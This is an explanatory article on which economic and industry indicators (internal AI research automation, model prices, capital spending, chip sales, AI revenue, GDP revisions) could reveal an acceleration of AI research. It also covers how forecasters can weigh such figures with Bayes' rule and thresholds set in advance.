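Bond and share prices reflect what investors know, and outsiders know little about how fast research is going inside AI companies. If AI began to speed up AI research, the earliest evidence would probably be in those companies' own records. Soto and colleagues write that an important technology usually gets better and cheaper first, then companies invest in it and adopt it, and productivity and jobs change last. Industry figures cover the first two of these stages.

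### How an acceleration could begin unnoticed

The national accounts could fail to show the start of an acceleration because BEA values a company's own research at cost. If a laboratory spends $10 billion a year on research and AI doubles what its researchers discover with that money, recorded investment is still $10 billion. GDP changes only when the laboratory spends more or customers pay for the better models.

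Those payments would be small at first relative to the economy. Anthropic's revenue is $65 billion a year, according to a chart Stewart (2026) published in *The Epoch Brief*. If that doubled and every extra dollar counted toward GDP, GDP would be 0.2 percent larger. BEA's November revision to third-quarter GDP was about that size.

The delays also add up. Suppose research speeds up in January, and a laboratory finishes a model in June that it had planned for December. Customers start paying for it over the summer, and BEA publishes its first estimate of third-quarter GDP in late October. Any productivity gain comes even later, once customers have reorganized their work.

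The share of new mathematics preprints that acknowledged using AI rose from 4 percent in April 2026 to 25 percent in August, when 6 percent credited AI with a substantial research contribution, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Some of the increase may be due to mathematicians becoming more willing to disclose their AI use. But even a complete transformation of mathematics would hardly affect GDP in the same year.

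Faster progress inside AI labs might also spread slowly. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes Anthropic's view that even AI able to design its own successors couldn't quickly learn what a drug does over decades of use. Ordinary bottlenecks would still determine how soon most people see changes.

Forecasters might not get a clear warning from AI labs either. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research center CSET, concludes that an "intelligence explosion" may be hard to detect or rule out in advance. It adds that almost all evidence on automated AI research comes from patchy, voluntary disclosures by companies.

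The next table shows roughly when each industry series would move if AI research sped up. The timings are judgments, since nobody has observed such a speedup.

| Series | What it measures | When it would probably move |
|---|---|---|
| Share of AI research done by AI | Automation inside a laboratory | Before or at the start |
| Length of tasks completed | What models can do | With the next models, within months |
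| Price of a fixed level of capability | How cheaply models can do it | Within months |
| AI revenue | What customers will pay | Months after better models go on sale |
| Capital spending | What companies expect to sell or use | Before the start, if companies see it coming |
| Chip sales | New computing capacity | Several months after orders, or longer in a shortage |
| Data center electricity | Capacity in operation | After companies install the chips |
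| Business adoption | How many companies use AI | Months to years later |

### How much AI research does AI do?

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that the company's model Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. "Led" means Claude did most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervised.

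凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from work records, messages and other documents from July and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how the company did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how automated the work was, on a scale from no AI to full autonomy. None of the work was fully autonomous, but Claude was at least a collaborator in over 90 percent of it.

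This series could give the earliest signal, but Anthropic's own model did the rating, and the figure covers only one company. It also counts work that crosses a threshold, so if a lot of work was just short of "led" in February, a modest improvement could have moved much of it across at once.

Claude's 26 percent share of research work doesn't measure how much faster research is going. Jones and Tonetti's weak-links formula gives a rough estimate. If the elasticity of substitution between research tasks is 0.5 and Claude does its share instantly, total research output rises by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − 0.26), or 1.35, because people still have to do the rest at their usual speed.

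Claims that AI makes researchers more productive have the same problem. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* compares three estimates of how much faster researchers would have to work to double the pace of AI progress: about 5 times (the author's guess), about 8 times (implied by a model from the AI Futures Project) and about 40 times (implied by Anthropic's statement). If progress rises as a fixed power of researchers' speed, a fourfold speedup would make progress 1.8, 1.6 or 1.3 times as fast, respectively.

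OpenAI's use of AI for research is also growing quickly. *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* (Emberson) values that use at the prices OpenAI charges customers. AI use is an input to research, so it can rise without producing more discoveries. It can't keep doubling every month for long, because a year at that pace would mean a 4,096-fold increase.

Tests of finished models are a useful check on these internal figures. Stewart reports that leading models can't yet automate AI research, based on Epoch AI's InnovationEval test. In November, however, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, beating the previous record of 169. That was above the trend of recent years, but Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, point out that it is a single result. Several models in a row above the trend would be much better evidence that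 research had sped up.

### Longer tasks and cheaper models

METR, an organization that tests AI models, estimates how long a human expert would need for the hardest software and machine learning tasks that a model completes half the time. Soto and colleagues note that this time has been doubling every several months. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from spring 2026, was at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR could measure without new tasks.

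That limit is a serious problem for anyone watching for an acceleration. A much better model could get the same result of "at least 16 hours", so the series would go flat just as progress sped up. Task length can also overstate what companies can do with a model. A 50 percent success rate is too low for much real work, and the measure leaves out the costs of running the model and fitting it into a company's systems.

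Prices are a better guide to whether using a model makes commercial sense. Epoch AI's *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) finds that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 47 percent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives the example of scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science. The cost fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in less than 18 months. This 750-fold fall is far steeper than the average, so a single example can be very misleading.

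Buyers may see a much smaller fall than 13-fold. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) finds that prices fell by about 10 percent a year for the same models, and by about 52 percent a year after adjusting for quality. The price of a completed task stopped falling because newer models use so many more tokens to reason through a problem. Removing benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data also changes Zhu's quality-adjusted rate a lot, but barely changes the ranking of the models.

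Epoch AI tracks the lowest price of a level of performance that AI has already reached. When that price falls, more uses become affordable. The price of a completed task is closer to what a company pays as it moves to newer models, and it is a better guide to whether AI is about to undercut human labor.

### What companies are building

Capital spending by large cloud companies measures their expectations, which may be wrong. A company orders a data center because it expects to sell the computing power or use it. Soto and colleagues add that the spending includes things unrelated to AI and that the headline figures leave out leased data centers. As companies lease more, those figures could increasingly understate the boom.

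In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* showed that capital spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. To keep building after that, they would have to borrow, sell assets or draw down their savings. Their spending would then depend more on interest rates and lenders, so a cut would be weaker evidence that they had lost faith in AI.

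Spending on the construction of U.S. data center buildings reached an annual pace of $85 billion, up 73 percent in a year (Downing, 2026, *Spending on U.S. data center buildings hits record $85 billion annual pace*). This Census Bureau figure excludes the servers inside. It is useful mainly as an early indicator, because the building has to come before the servers. If construction spending flattened while total capital spending kept rising, companies might be running into shortages or spending more on filling buildings they had already started.

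Chip sales are a closer measure of actual capacity. Josh You reports in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023 it grew sixfold. Bogaart and colleagues say that any further slowdown isn't statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips.

Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the total stock of computing power grew 2.6-fold over the year, while the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold. Agent capacity grew faster because newer chips suit that work better than their raw speed suggests. Measuring only raw computing power would therefore have missed more than half of the growth in capacity to run agents.

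The estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* use the chips' published specifications rather than their performance in practice, and most have a margin of error of about a factor of 1.5 in either direction. They also include chips that companies have received but not yet switched on.

Even a working chip may have no valuable use. Stewart cites an estimate from *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) that the chips shipped through 2027 could run 30 million to 170 million leading-model agents at once, supplying as many hours as 140 million to 720 million full-time workers. The estimate is based on forecasts of memory production. It covers what the hardware could support, and nobody knows whether customers will want that much.

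Electricity use could show how much of the hardware is running. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* tracks AI chips that, in early 2026, would have drawn over 10 gigawatts at full power. A whole data center needs roughly twice as much power as its chips, which implies a total of over 20 gigawatts. By July, Epoch AI put AI's worldwide power use at tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York state's.

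Figures based on the chips' maximum power measure capacity, not use. Metered electricity would be more informative. If a site with a maximum draw of 100 megawatts averages 80, its servers are probably busy. But metered electricity doesn't show whether those servers are training models or serving customers. It also understates growth in AI output, because each new generation of chips does more work with the same power.

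### Why OpenAI's revenue fell by $20 billion overnight

Revenue is better evidence of demand for AI than capital spending because it shows that customers are willing to pay. But companies have some freedom in how they count it. In September 2026, news outlets reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was $70 billion. In October they corrected the figure to $50 billion. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) explains why.

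Both OpenAI and Anthropic sell some of their services through cloud companies, which keep a share of the price. Suppose a customer pays $100 and the cloud company keeps $20. Anthropic records $100 of revenue and a $20 expense. For certain partner sales, OpenAI records only the $80 it receives. Both methods comply with US accounting rules and give the same profit. The $70 billion figure came from an attempt to restate OpenAI's revenue by Anthropic's method, because investors wanted to compare the two companies.

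The choice of figure for OpenAI can change which company looks bigger. Epoch AI's chart puts Anthropic at $65 billion, so OpenAI is ahead at $70 billion and behind at $50 billion. The chart gives $40 billion for OpenAI, presumably from an earlier month. Anyone who treated $70 billion as September's revenue and $50 billion as October's would conclude that sales had fallen 29 percent, although the business hadn't changed.

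"Annualized" revenue can also mislead. Companies usually calculate it by multiplying a recent month's revenue by 12. If monthly revenue doubles steadily over a year, 12 times December's revenue is about 35 percent more than the company earned that year.

Adding up revenue along the supply chain would count some money twice, just as adding tire sales to car sales would count some tires twice. *‘Now, compute is revenue’* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Nvidia's data center revenue rose 117 percent in a year. That revenue is mostly other companies' spending on building capacity, so it belongs with capital spending rather than user demand.

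Even correctly counted revenue doesn't measure what users gain. Suppose two insurers each pay $6 million a year for the same model. It saves one of them $15 million of work and the other, which hasn't canceled yet, only $1 million. AI revenue is $12 million and total savings are $16 million. If the model saved each insurer $15 million, savings would rise to $30 million but revenue would still be $12 million. In either case, capital spending that year could be zero if the provider already had enough servers.

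Falling prices can also hide growth in use. If a service becomes 13 times cheaper, revenue stays constant only if customers use 13 times as much of it.

### How many companies really use it?

Of the industry measures, business adoption of AI is the closest to the wider economy. The Census Bureau updates its survey every two weeks, and its estimate that about 18 percent of companies used AI in the winter of 2025 to 2026 is a representative starting point. Soto and colleagues find that use has kept rising.

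The survey counts a company that uses AI once to write an advertisement the same as one that uses it to run a whole department. Adoption could therefore reach 100 percent without much effect on output, or stay flat while existing users did far more with AI. Stewart reports that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled, which is more informative than the number of people who have ever tried it. The best measure would be the share of their work that companies depend on AI to do, but that is much harder to ask about in a short survey.

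### Does revenue cover the cost of the capital?

Comparing AI revenue with the cost of the equipment behind it shows how far investment has run ahead of sales. The revenue that the equipment needs to earn is roughly

required revenue = capital × (1 ÷ useful life + rate of return) + running costs

Nobody publishes the value of all AI capital, so it has to be estimated. Rindels and Mericle at Goldman Sachs put AI investment at about $600 billion in 2026. If investment doubled each year, in line with the recent growth of Nvidia's sales, it was $300 billion in 2025 and $150 billion in 2024, and the three years total about $1 trillion.

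Chip purchases suggest that the assumed totals for American AI investment are reasonable. Epoch AI's figures show worldwide purchases of about $60 billion in the fourth quarter of 2025, an annual rate of $240 billion. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 percent of AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States, which would make the American share about $170 billion. If chips are half the cost of a complete data center, American investment was around $350 billion a year at the end of 2025, between the assumed totals for 2025 and 2026.

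The right revenue figure for OpenAI here is $70 billion, which includes the cloud companies' share of each sale because that share also helps pay for servers. OpenAI reports a different figure. Adding Anthropic's $65 billion gives combined revenue of $135 billion.

The table shows the revenue needed for $1 trillion of capital to earn a 10 percent return, before running costs.

| Assumed life | Depreciation per year | Return | Revenue needed | Share covered by $135 billion |
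|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 years | $167bn | $100bn | $267bn | 51% |
| 5 years | $200bn | $100bn | $300bn | 45% |
| 3 years | $333bn | $100bn | $433bn | 31% |
| 2 years | $500bn | $100bn | $600bn | 23% |

If the capital lasts five years, the two companies' sales cover a little under half of what it needs to earn. Based on Korinek and McKelvey's cost estimates for 2025, including electricity and staff would raise the required amount by perhaps a tenth. Including the laboratories' research salaries would raise it further.

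The gap is probably smaller than this. The $135 billion leaves out AI sales by Google, Microsoft and others, as well as what companies such as Meta earn by using AI in their own products. Some of the equipment also isn't running yet. If that share is a quarter, the requirement with a five-year life falls to $225 billion, and the two companies cover 60 percent of it. Buildings also last far longer than five years, which lowers the requirement further. But chip lifetimes are uncertain enough that the gap could easily be larger, so the calculation can't show whether the boom is profitable.

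Anthropic alone looks healthier. It spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year, according to Epoch AI. Its $65 billion of revenue is about 1.6 times that, but the revenue also has to cover salaries and the cloud companies' share. This is consistent with the wider calculation because Anthropic pays only for the computing it uses, while the cloud companies bear the cost of idle or unfinished capacity. Anthropic's computing bill has also been quadrupling each year, and Mills notes that the company has signed new deals set to cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

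### What a change in the gap would mean

Whether the gap is widening or narrowing is more informative than its size, because the errors in the calculation probably change slowly. If capital keeps doubling every year, the required revenue doubles too. Actual revenue would still cover 45 percent of that requirement if it also doubled each year, but if it tripled each year, it would cover 68 percent after one year and 101 percent after two.

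A widening gap between capital and revenue would usually suggest that companies had built too much, but it could also be a sign of takeoff. If AI became good enough at research, a laboratory might use more of its chips to improve its own models and sell less computing to customers. Its capital would then grow while its revenue stalled, even though progress was speeding up. Price competition could also widen the gap by passing most of the benefit to users.

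The gap can also close for bad reasons. If companies stop investing, the revenue they need falls as their equipment wears out. A shortage of computing would let companies charge more for the same service, which would raise revenue without enabling users to do more.

Data on how busy the servers are and who is paying would help to separate these cases.

| What happens together | Most plausible explanation |
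|---|---|
| Capital rises, revenue is flat, many servers are idle | Companies have built too much |
| Capital rises, revenue is flat, servers are busy with research | Laboratories are putting their own research ahead of sales, possibly because it is speeding up |
| Revenue rises, servers are busy, buyers are mostly technology companies | Strong demand in one industry, or AI companies selling to one another |
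| Revenue rises, servers are busy, buyers come from many industries and renew their contracts | AI is useful across much of the economy |
| Revenue catches up while investment falls | The building boom is ending |

The pattern in the fourth row would be the best evidence of gains beyond the AI industry. High use rules out a glut, and spending by hospitals, insurers and manufacturers is harder to explain as AI companies buying from one another. Renewals matter because a company that is only experimenting can stop paying after a year. If the price of a completed task was also steady or falling, a shortage would be unlikely to explain the higher revenue.

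The second row is harder to confirm from outside. Electricity data could show that the servers were busy, but only the laboratory would know what they were doing. Anthropic has started to publish how it allocates its computing power, and its first figures cover one week in July 2026. Regular figures from several laboratories, checked by outsiders, would make it much easier to distinguish research from idle capacity.

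Even the fourth pattern could come from an ordinary successful technology. A takeoff would also require growth to speed up. If AI revenue doubled in 12 months, then in eight, then in five, with servers busy and customers in many industries, that would be much stronger evidence of a takeoff than three doublings of 12 months each.

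## How far should one new figure move a forecast?

OpenAI's reported revenue changed because of an accounting convention. Official statistics also change after publication as better data arrive, and these revisions are often as large as the AI effects forecasters are looking for.

### When the figures come out

BEA publishes its first estimate of GDP about 30 days after a quarter ends, a second after about 60 days and a third after about 90 (BEA, 2026). It revises these estimates in an annual update each fall and in a larger one about every five years, because sources such as tax records can take years to become available. In 2026, BEA first published GDI for each of the first three quarters with its second estimate of GDP. It takes about 80 days to publish its full accounts of international transactions and first revises them about 80 days later.

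Productivity figures follow the same timetable because their output data come from GDP. Nonfarm businesses make up about 76 percent of the economy. If they accounted for all of a 0.9 percentage point revision to quarterly GDP growth, and hours worked didn't change, their productivity growth would change by about 1.2 points.

### How 2026's growth figures changed

The table follows four quarters through successive releases, mostly as listed in BEA's *GDP Price Index* (2026). All figures are annual rates.

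| Quarter | First estimate | Second | Third | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | 1.4% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Q1 2026 | 2.0% | 1.6% | 2.1% | 2.5% |
| Q2 2026 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| Q3 2026 | 3.4% | 4.3% | Due around the end of December | 4.3% |

BEA revised its estimate of GDP growth in the first quarter of 2026 down in May and up in June. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 1st Quarter 2026* (2026) attributes the May cut mainly to lower figures for inventories and health care spending. In June, new trade data lowered the estimate of imports, including capital goods, and estimated GDP growth rose to 2.1 percent, according to BEA's *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026). The same release cut estimated growth in final sales to private domestic purchasers from 2.4 to 1.7 percent. Whether the June release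 made someone more or less optimistic would have depended on whether they followed GDP or private demand.

GDI didn't settle the matter. BEA estimated first-quarter GDI growth at 0.9 percent in May and 1.2 percent in June, both well below GDP growth. But on the figures available in May, GDI had grown 1.1 percentage points faster than GDP in the fourth quarter of 2025. BEA also raised its estimate of GDI growth for the second quarter of 2026 from 2.2 to 2.6 percent in September, then lowered it to 2.3 percent in November.

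The third quarter had the largest revision in the table. BEA raised its estimate of real growth by 0.9 points but nominal growth by only 0.6 points, from 5.6 to 6.2 percent, so about a third of the upward revision to real growth came from lower measured inflation. According to Econbrowser, BEA raised its figures for both AI-related investment and AI-related imports, so the two revisions at least partly offset each other in AI's net contribution to growth.

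### How the Fed staff's estimate changed

Estimates of AI's contribution to growth change as the data are revised. Econbrowser's *AI Capex and Accounting for US GDP Growth* (2026) gives Soto and colleagues' estimate for the first quarter of 2026 as 0.63 percentage points, with GDP growing at 1.6 percent. Soto and colleagues published an estimate of 0.73 points in July, after BEA had raised its growth figure to 2.1 percent.

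BEA's June revision probably explains the difference. The growth rates match the May and June releases, and lower imports of capital goods would raise any estimate that subtracts imported computers.

AI's contribution therefore rose by 0.1 points, but its share of growth fell from 39 to 35 percent because GDP growth was revised up proportionally more. At the latest growth rate of 2.5 percent, a contribution of 0.73 points would be 29 percent of growth, although the September update may also have changed the contribution.

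### Are AI's effects larger than the revisions?

From 2000 to 2024, the first and third estimates of quarterly GDP growth differed by an average of 0.52 percentage points, according to BEA. Revisions have more than halved since the early 2010s, so the 0.9-point revision for the third quarter of 2026 was unusually large. The average change from the first estimate to the latest one is larger, at 1.2 points (BEA 2023). Estimated growth for the fourth quarter of 2025 has fallen by the same amount so far. BEA's early estimates get the direction of GDP right 95 percent of the time, but forecasters looking for AI's effects also need to know how much GDP grew.

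Furman estimates that data centers alone have raised GDP by about 0.3 percent, based on a simulation using the Fed's large model of the American economy. Including the stock-market gains that came with them raises the estimate to 0.6 percent. The simulation leaves out any productivity gains from AI, and Furman warns that it is only one model. Spread over the two years or so since the boom began, these effects come to about 0.15 and 0.3 percentage points of growth a year.

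The table compares them with typical revisions and with Korinek and colleagues' scenarios for 2030.

| | Points of annual GDP growth |
|---|---|
| Data centers alone, Furman | About 0.15 |
| Data centers and stock-market gains, Furman | About 0.3 |
| Modest AI scenario compared with no AI | 0.4 |
| *Average revision, first to third estimate* | *0.5* |
| Net AI investment, first quarter of 2026, Soto and colleagues | 0.73 |
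| *Average revision, first to latest estimate* | *1.2* |
| Substantial AI scenario compared with no AI | 3.4 |
| Extreme AI scenario compared with no AI | 13.4 |

One quarter's GDP growth can't reveal the effects at the top of the table. Averaging over a year helps, because errors in different quarters partly cancel. If the errors were unrelated, the typical error in a four-quarter average would be about half that in a single quarter. The bottom two effects are far larger than any normal revision, so data errors wouldn't hide them for long.

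### Weighing a signal

Even a figure that BEA never revised would need interpreting. Its value as evidence depends on how much likelier it is if transformative AI is near than if it isn't. This is the likelihood ratio, and Bayes' rule says that

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 20 percent means odds of 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25.

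Suppose a forecaster sees a 20 percent chance that AI will transform the economy within ten years. Productivity then grows by 4 percent in a year, which the forecaster judges five times as likely if transformative AI is near as if it is not. The odds rise from 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25 to 0.25 × 5 = 1.25, and the probability rises to 1.25 ÷ 2.25, or about 56 percent.

Suppose instead the news is that AI investment added 1 percentage point to economic growth. Companies build data centers when they expect large profits, whether or not they turn out to be right, so the forecaster judges this figure only 1.5 times as likely if transformative AI is near as if it is not. The odds rise to 0.375 and the probability to about 27 percent.

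Both ratios are invented. Nobody has observed an economy just before transformative AI, so no data can show how often these figures would appear in one. The result also depends heavily on the ratio chosen. With a ratio of 2 instead of 5, the productivity figure would raise the probability to only 33 percent, and with a ratio of 10 it would raise it to 71 percent.

Past data can at least show how often a figure appears in ordinary times. In Soto and colleagues' series, the net contribution fell from 1.01 points in the second quarter of 2025 to 0.14 in the fourth. The same categories averaged about 0.3 points in 2022, before the boom. One quarter at 1 point is therefore weak evidence of anything lasting. Carollo and colleagues think the recent pickup in productivity probably has causes that predate the spread of generative AI. If so, growth at the recent pace would be about as likely either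 way, and the ratio would be close to 1.

### Why related figures can't be counted twice

If both figures arrived in the same year, multiplying their ratios would give 7.5 and raise the probability to 65 percent, but that would be correct only if the figures were independent of each other both when transformative AI is near and when it isn't. They aren't independent, because building data centers raises output, which is used to calculate productivity, and a strong economy raises both investment and productivity.

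The second ratio should instead measure how much more likely the investment figure is *given* that productivity has already grown by 4 percent. If that ratio is 1.1, the probability rises only from 56 to 58 percent. Chip sales, capital spending and Nvidia's revenue overlap even more, since they often record the same purchase at different stages.

Watching many indicators also makes a false alarm more likely. If a forecaster follows 12 unrelated series and each has a 10 percent chance of a false alarm in a given year, the chance of at least one that year is 72 percent.

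### What if nothing happens?

How far a year without 4 percent productivity growth should move a forecast depends on how likely that growth was in the first place, even when a year with it has a likelihood ratio of 5. The next table shows two invented cases, both starting from a forecast of 20 percent.

| | Chance of a 4% year if transformative AI is near | Chance if it isn't | Probability after a 4% year | Probability after a year without one |
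|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast indicator | 50% | 10% | 56% | 12% |
| Slow indicator | 5% | 1% | 56% | 19% |

Productivity probably responds slowly to AI because companies need time to reorganize, so a year of ordinary growth should barely change the forecast. Soto and colleagues similarly argue that because most companies still use AI only lightly, the lack of a large effect in 2026 doesn't rule out one later. Data from inside an AI laboratory should change sooner, so a long period without change there would be stronger evidence against a near-term takeoff.

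Revisions weaken slow indicators in particular, because when the real event is rare, even occasional false reports make up a large share of all reports. Suppose early data correctly show 4 percent growth in nine out of ten years that truly have it, but also wrongly show it in 2 percent of other years. In the slow case, the chance of such a report is 6.4 percent if transformative AI is near and 2.9 percent if it isn't. The ratio of these chances drops from 5 to about 2.2, and the probability that transformative AI is near rises only to 36 percent.

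### Forecasts already on record

Forecasters can base their starting probability on existing forecasts. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters (people with unusually accurate forecasting records) when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026).

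A forecaster whose median is 2050 gives substantial probability to earlier dates, possibly including the 2030s. But the answers are conditional on the milestone arriving this century, so anyone who doubts that it will should put the chance of reaching it by 2050 below one-half. The question is also about what AI can do, and economic growth could follow much later. Two panels can have similar medians even if the people within each panel disagree.

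Forecasts of the economic effects vary more. Aghion and Bunel's estimate of what AI will add to productivity growth is more than seven times Acemoglu's. Korinek and colleagues give scenarios for 2030 that range from 2.4 percent GDP growth with modest change to 15.4 percent with extreme change, but they don't assign probabilities to them.

A median can hide most of the disagreement in such a range. If a forecaster gave the modest scenario a 60 percent chance, the substantial one 30 percent and the extreme one 10 percent, median growth would be 2.4 percent but average growth would be 4.6 percent. If a new figure then led the forecaster to raise the extreme scenario to 20 percent and lower the modest one to 50 percent, the average would rise by 1.3 points and the median would stay the same. Comparing medians over time could therefore miss a large change in the forecaster's views.

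### Writing the thresholds down first

Many of the indicators can be interpreted to fit almost any view. Someone convinced that AI is transforming the economy can attribute weak productivity to the J-curve, and a skeptic can attribute strong productivity to recovery from the slump of 2022. Each may be right, but neither would learn much from the data. Forecasters can avoid this problem by deciding what a result would mean before they see it.

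Soto and colleagues name some developments that might signal a broader economic change, including a widening productivity gap between the industries most and least exposed to AI, but they don't say how wide the gap would have to be. In their data, it grew from 0.3 points at the end of 2024 to 1.3 in the first quarter of 2026. It had already reached 1.8 points in early 2019, before generative AI, and 2.3 in mid-2020, during the pandemic. A forecaster who chose a threshold of 1 point after seeing the recent rise would report a signal, but there would be no signal for one who had required the gap to exceed its previous high since the series began in 2007.

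A useful threshold also specifies which release counts. If the threshold was first-quarter growth of at least 2 percent, the April 2026 estimate met it, the May estimate fell short and the June estimate met it again. Waiting for the annual update avoids most of these reversals but takes several months longer.

The forecaster should also write down the new probability for each possible result. In the fast case above, a 4 percent year has an 18 percent chance. That result would raise the forecast to 56 percent, and any other would lower it to 12. Weighted by their chances, the two forecasts average 20 percent, the starting probability. Someone who planned to move to 56 percent after a 4 percent year but stay at 20 otherwise would be making a mistake, because those forecasts average 26 percent, not 20. Either the other results should lower the probability of transformative AI, or the starting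 probability is too low.

Forecasters sometimes have to change a threshold, as when the Census Bureau reworded its survey question in 2025 and the level of reported AI use jumped. They can then record the reason and publish the result under both the old rule and the new one.
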